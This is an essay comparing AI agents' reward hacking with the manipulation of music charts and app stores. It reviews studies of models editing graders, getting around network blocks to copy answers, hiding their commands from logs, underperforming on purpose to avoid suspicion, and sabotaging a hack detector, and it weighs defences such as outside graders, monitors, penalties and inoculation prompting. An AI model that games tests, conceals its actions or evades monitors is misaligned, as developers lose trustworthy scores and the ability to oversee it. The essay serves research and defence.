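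Loose instructions explain the copied log records better than the invented accuracy figures, since nobody who asks for a trained model wants an empty file. If vague wording were the main cause, clearer wording should reduce the cheating. Rogero reproduces METR's 2025 results for a task on which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the model was told not to cheat, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Differences of that size could be chance, but none of the wordings brought the rate below 70%.

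Concealment is even harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The late version of o3 also broke explicit promises, and in one published transcript it described its plan as deception before carrying it out.

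Even so, an agent that cheats against clear instructions may not be aiming at the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of the o3 study, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests and does so without thinking about a grader. A model that acts only to satisfy the grader may also behave perfectly while the grader rewards good work. Counting shortcuts therefore cannot establish what a model is aiming at, but changing its beliefs about the grader can at least show whether those beliefs affect its behaviour.

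Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, takes a position between the two readings. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely raising their scores in unintended ways. It calls this behavior "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like that of a system that wants to do well in training and tests. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward on the current task is only one of several things such a system might want, and that others may be at least as plausible.

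## Defences tried on AI agents, compared with those of the platforms

A chart compiler doesn't need to know why a shop inflates its sales in order to stop it. Several defences against reward hacking also work whatever the model's goal, and most resemble measures that chart compilers or app stores have tried.

### Moving the grader out of reach

SoundScan counted sales from till scans, so shop assistants could no longer raise a record's rank by moving it up a list. Similarly, a developer can score an agent's work with a copy of the grader that the agent can't edit.

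*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two protections on agents that had to improve small prediction programs, which judged credit risk, recognised images or classified the sentiment of a sentence. The agents could edit everything in their folder, including the script that calculated their score. One protection calculated the score with an outside copy of the script, and the other stopped the prediction program from reading the test data while it was learning. The tests used a scripted attacker that always tried both to tamper with the scoring and to train on the test data, as well as ordinary agents that were asked only to raise the score.

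| Protection | Scripted attacker alters the score | Scripted attacker reads the test data | Ordinary agents alter the score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Outside grader | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data closed | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents edited the scoring script in half their runs, but none of these edits affected the score once the grader was outside the folder. The protection raised the median running time by about 25% to 31%. For a control agent that changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%, so most of the extra time came from rechecking the work of agents that kept making changes.

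The study was small, with three tasks, two old, weak language models, and 240 ordinary runs per model under each arrangement. The 50% figure combines two kinds of agent, so one kind may have edited the script every time and the other never. Any edit counted as an attempt, even a harmless one, although the reported scores were often well above the true ones. The fall to zero is unsurprising, because an agent could have changed the outside copy only by breaking out of its folder, which the study did not test.

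In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested stronger models on coding tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks, where they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided this loss. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but less well for models that also wrote code to fit the tests they could see.

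A chart compiler faces a similar choice about whether to publish its rules. If ARIA kept its rules secret, the chart would be harder to game, but an honest label wouldn't know which sales counted.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives some further evidence that access to the scoring function makes cheating more likely. OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as on another set. METR noted that the first set may also have been harder, and that it had run the two sets with different software.

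### Searching a test for loopholes before using it

Researchers learned how sellers of fake Twitter accounts and app installs worked by buying from them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, did something similar with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Their program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to cheat on a benchmark. The agent works out which files and signals a test-taker can influence, checks them for eight known kinds of flaw, then builds a method of cheating and runs it. It may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

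BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, a nine-line file made the tests report success. These results show how far an agent could cheat but don't measure how far ordinary agents do. But Wang and colleagues also cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model that copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the projects' histories. Its claimed score was 81.4%.

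Repairing the flaws once often failed. After a second coding agent patched each benchmark, the original method of cheating stopped working almost everywhere. But BenchJack found new methods when it was run again, and the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues put those four through repeated rounds of attack and repair. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were hackable, and two of the benchmarks had no hackable tasks left.

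These four already had sound designs, such as a strong separation between agent and grader. Some of the others ran both in the same process, which a patch cannot fix. Their owners would have to redesign them, or users could give their scores less weight. Zero also means only that BenchJack, using one coding agent, found nothing more, and a more capable agent might find something.

The sellers of Twitter accounts recovered in much the same way within two weeks of Twitter's purge. But investigators can buy fake accounts only after somebody has started selling them, whereas a benchmark's designers can run BenchJack before publishing any scores. The designers also don't have to pay fraudsters or mislead customers.

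### Closing one route at a time

Google said it would filter out manipulative installs while still allowing developers to pay for installs. Qwen, the team that builds language models at the Chinese company Alibaba, tried a comparable filter on a coding agent. The team trained the agent to fix real bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Other programmers had already fixed these bugs, so each project's later history contained the answers.

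According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team first removed the links and labels that led to later versions of the code. Later in training, agents got around this by reconnecting to GitHub or downloading the history with other commands. Cutting off internet access would have stopped them, but they needed it to install software and read documentation, so the team instead blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a network tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading transcripts by hand, the team concluded that it had "effectively eliminated" the cheating. The report gives no rate for the cheating that remained.

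Four months later the team was less confident. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that cleaning histories and restricting internet access did not fully stop agents from retrieving ready-made solutions during training. They did so in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Training would therefore tend to make this shortcut more common.

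The team responded with a monitor that examined the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. The team regularly reviewed new transcripts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows averages across three benchmarks. I added the first two rows to get the third.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
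| Passed, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total fell even though apparently honest passes rose by half, so a developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more. The monitor also flagged far fewer attempts of any kind, 1.3% instead of 37.8%. But the same monitor was used both to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so any shortcut missing from its list would appear as honest work.

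Blocking a route early may have a more lasting effect. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked this kind of copying throughout training, and the model did slightly worse when the block was lifted. The paper attributes this to the model never having learned to use the shortcut well. This is a single model, but the result suggests that an agent gains little from a route that never earned it a reward. Some developers now combine several defences. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, describes cleaning up tasks, attacking them before use and auditing the agent throughout training.

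### Asking a model not to cheat

Apple's rules prohibit chart manipulation, yet Freecash nearly topped its American chart. Unenforced rules did little to restrain o3 either. METR added four different instructions to a programming task, ran the model 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. A plain request not to cheat made no difference. When METR presented the task as work for medical researchers and asked for no shortcuts, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, compared with 16 without the request, a difference that could easily be chance.

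The model seemed to understand what people wanted. On another task, METR asked it ten times whether its plan to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

The wording of the instructions made much more difference in Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. On the simpler tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with the loosest instructions, but 1% and 33% of the time, respectively, with the strictest. Stricter wording helped less on harder tasks, cutting GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

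These results conflict with METR's less than they first appear to. Even the loosest instructions prohibited changing the tests, so a bare prohibition achieved little in either study. The strictest instructions also told the model to stop and explain the problem if the tests were wrong, which gave it an acceptable alternative to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added a formal way to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the harder tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. This option may also help less on a task that is difficult but possible, like METR's.

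A developer can reward a model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Charts have no equivalent, since a label can't earn a high position by admitting that nobody wants its record. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward such reports. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that the reward has to exceed the expected reward from cheating. But a generous reward also gives the model an incentive to give up on tasks it could solve, so the developer has to check some of its reports.

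### How an uncaught hack changes the agent

Spotify can subtract fake plays from a song's total without changing the song. But when an AI agent raises its score with a hack during training, the training also makes the agent use that hack more often.

Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating always passes, and honest work passes half the time. Suppose also that each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its average score. The ratio of cheating to honest work then doubles every round, and after seven rounds the agent cheats in 56% of its attempts. If a check catches half of the cheating and gives it no reward, cheating earns the same as honest work and stays at 1%. On harder tasks, where honest work passes only 10% of the time, the check would have to catch 90% of the cheating to keep it at 1%.

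Late detection does more harm with an AI agent than with a chart. A developer who discovers the hack afterwards can correct the scores, but training has already changed the agent. Going back to an earlier saved version means losing all the training since.

People also learn from successful cheating. Michael Smith, for example, got better at hiding his plays over several years. But a label that gets away with buying plays does not usually go on to sabotage the chart compiler's software, whereas there is some evidence that a model might do something comparable.

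In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking in coding tasks used to train Claude. According to Rogero's summary, these models became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Hochberg reports that when the researchers asked the model in their main experiment to write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in conversation but not when they worked as agents.

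The models had received information about how to cheat before this training, so the results don't show how often normal training would produce such behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar pattern in another model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about ways to cheat. They then placed it in invented situations, such as a trading firm where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to hack behaved worse than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes.

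### Telling a model that hacking is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that task. The technique is meant to keep the model from learning wider misbehaviour along with the hacking. It largely did so in their experiments, though it does not stop the hacking itself. Jose and Stastny also found that inoculated models still hacked, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack.

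Nobody fully understands why giving a model permission to cheat during training can keep it from learning to misbehave in other ways. One plausible explanation is that a model with permission is following instructions when it cheats, so training does not reward it for defying them. Similarly, a person who bluffs at poker doesn't learn to lie to friends. Google accepted paid installs for a different reason: it thought some were legitimate, and was not trying to keep developers honest in other respects.

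The timing of the permission seems to matter. Jose and Stastny trained another set of models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, then let them learn to hack on tasks that did not give permission. These models spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's stated opinion of hacking therefore did not reliably indicate what it would learn from hacking.

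The evidence for inoculation is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. A developer who tested an inoculated model only in other contexts could wrongly conclude that it was safe. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves recommended the technique as one defence among several.

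### Reruns, logs and hidden copies

A developer can run the same model on the same task many times, whereas a chart compiler sees a record's release only once. If the model cheats in 1% of runs, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The developer can then change a single instruction or permission and measure how the rate of cheating changes, as METR did when it asked models not to cheat.

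A developer can also keep a hidden version of a test, with different questions of equal difficulty. If an agent scores 90% on the public version and 60% on the hidden one, the public score probably reflects leaked answers or code written to fit the visible tests. A song's popularity can't be checked this way, because there is only one public to measure, and a label's fake plays are counted along with the real ones.

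Impossible tasks also show how much cheating a monitor misses. Platforms can learn this only by buying fakes, and only for the sellers they buy from. Zhong and colleagues knew that every pass was cheating, so they could check their monitors against all of them. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the harder ones, even with the agent's full transcript to examine. A developer relying on such a monitor for harder work would miss at least a third of the cheating.

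These advantages depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere, and some models can tell when they are being tested. They also depend on accurate records. Hochberg reports that in the Hugging Face incident, agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, although OpenAI found no effect on the logs its own monitors used. In October 2026, METR recommended protecting logging tools as critical security infrastructure. The logs need the same protection as the grader because an agent that can edit either can change what the developer sees.

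### Prison, fines and lost reputation

A court could punish Michael Smith with prison and forfeiture, and SoundScan could threaten to ruin the shop in Raleigh. A model has no money or career to lose, and prison has no clear equivalent for it.

People cheat less than AI agents on the same tests, perhaps partly because they fear losing their reputation. METR paid human test-takers according to their scores, yet knew of only one who had cheated the way the models it tested did. It cautioned that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

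Punishing an AI agent may not stop it from reoffending. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But Anchor had been instructed to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. The experiment shows that a sanction can fail when it leaves an agent's instructions unchanged, but it provides little evidence about agents whose instructions give them a reason to avoid sanctions.

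For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a fine is a penalty during training. Suppose a pass earns one point and a failure earns none. If a monitor catches cheating with probability p and deducts F points each time, cheating earns 1 − pF points on average. A one-point penalty leaves cheating with a higher average score than an honest failure unless the monitor catches every case, but a ten-point penalty makes the average lower if the monitor catches more than one case in ten.

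*HACKTRACE* (2026) found a similar difference between weak and strong penalties. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of a coding model's passes came from cheating. With a weak penalty, the share was still 30% to 39% at the end of training. A penalty ten times as large cut it to 1.5%, and the model passed honestly in 31% of all attempts, up from between 5% and 8%. A separate AI judge counted the cheating, which makes this better evidence than a monitor's measurements of its own success.

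Such a penalty changes the model itself, whereas a fine gives a person a reason to behave differently. Penalising only the cheating that a monitor detects may also teach a model to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating. Hochberg and METR both see more promise in fixing the loophole, so that cheating brings no reward whether or not anyone notices it.

A model may still respond to consequences it expects. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and usually broke it when it expected a reward for finishing the task. This resembles deterrence, except it works through the model's beliefs about its score. If those beliefs changed, or if the model concluded that nobody was grading it, the restraint might disappear.

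Courts, contracts and the loss of customers can deter the companies that build and run agents. If a developer advertised a score its model got by cheating, a regulator could fine the developer as it would a business that buys reviews. The cheating would again be hard to detect, because the developer usually holds the transcripts. Hochberg therefore proposes that developers report incidents, fixes and the results of independent checks to an outside body.
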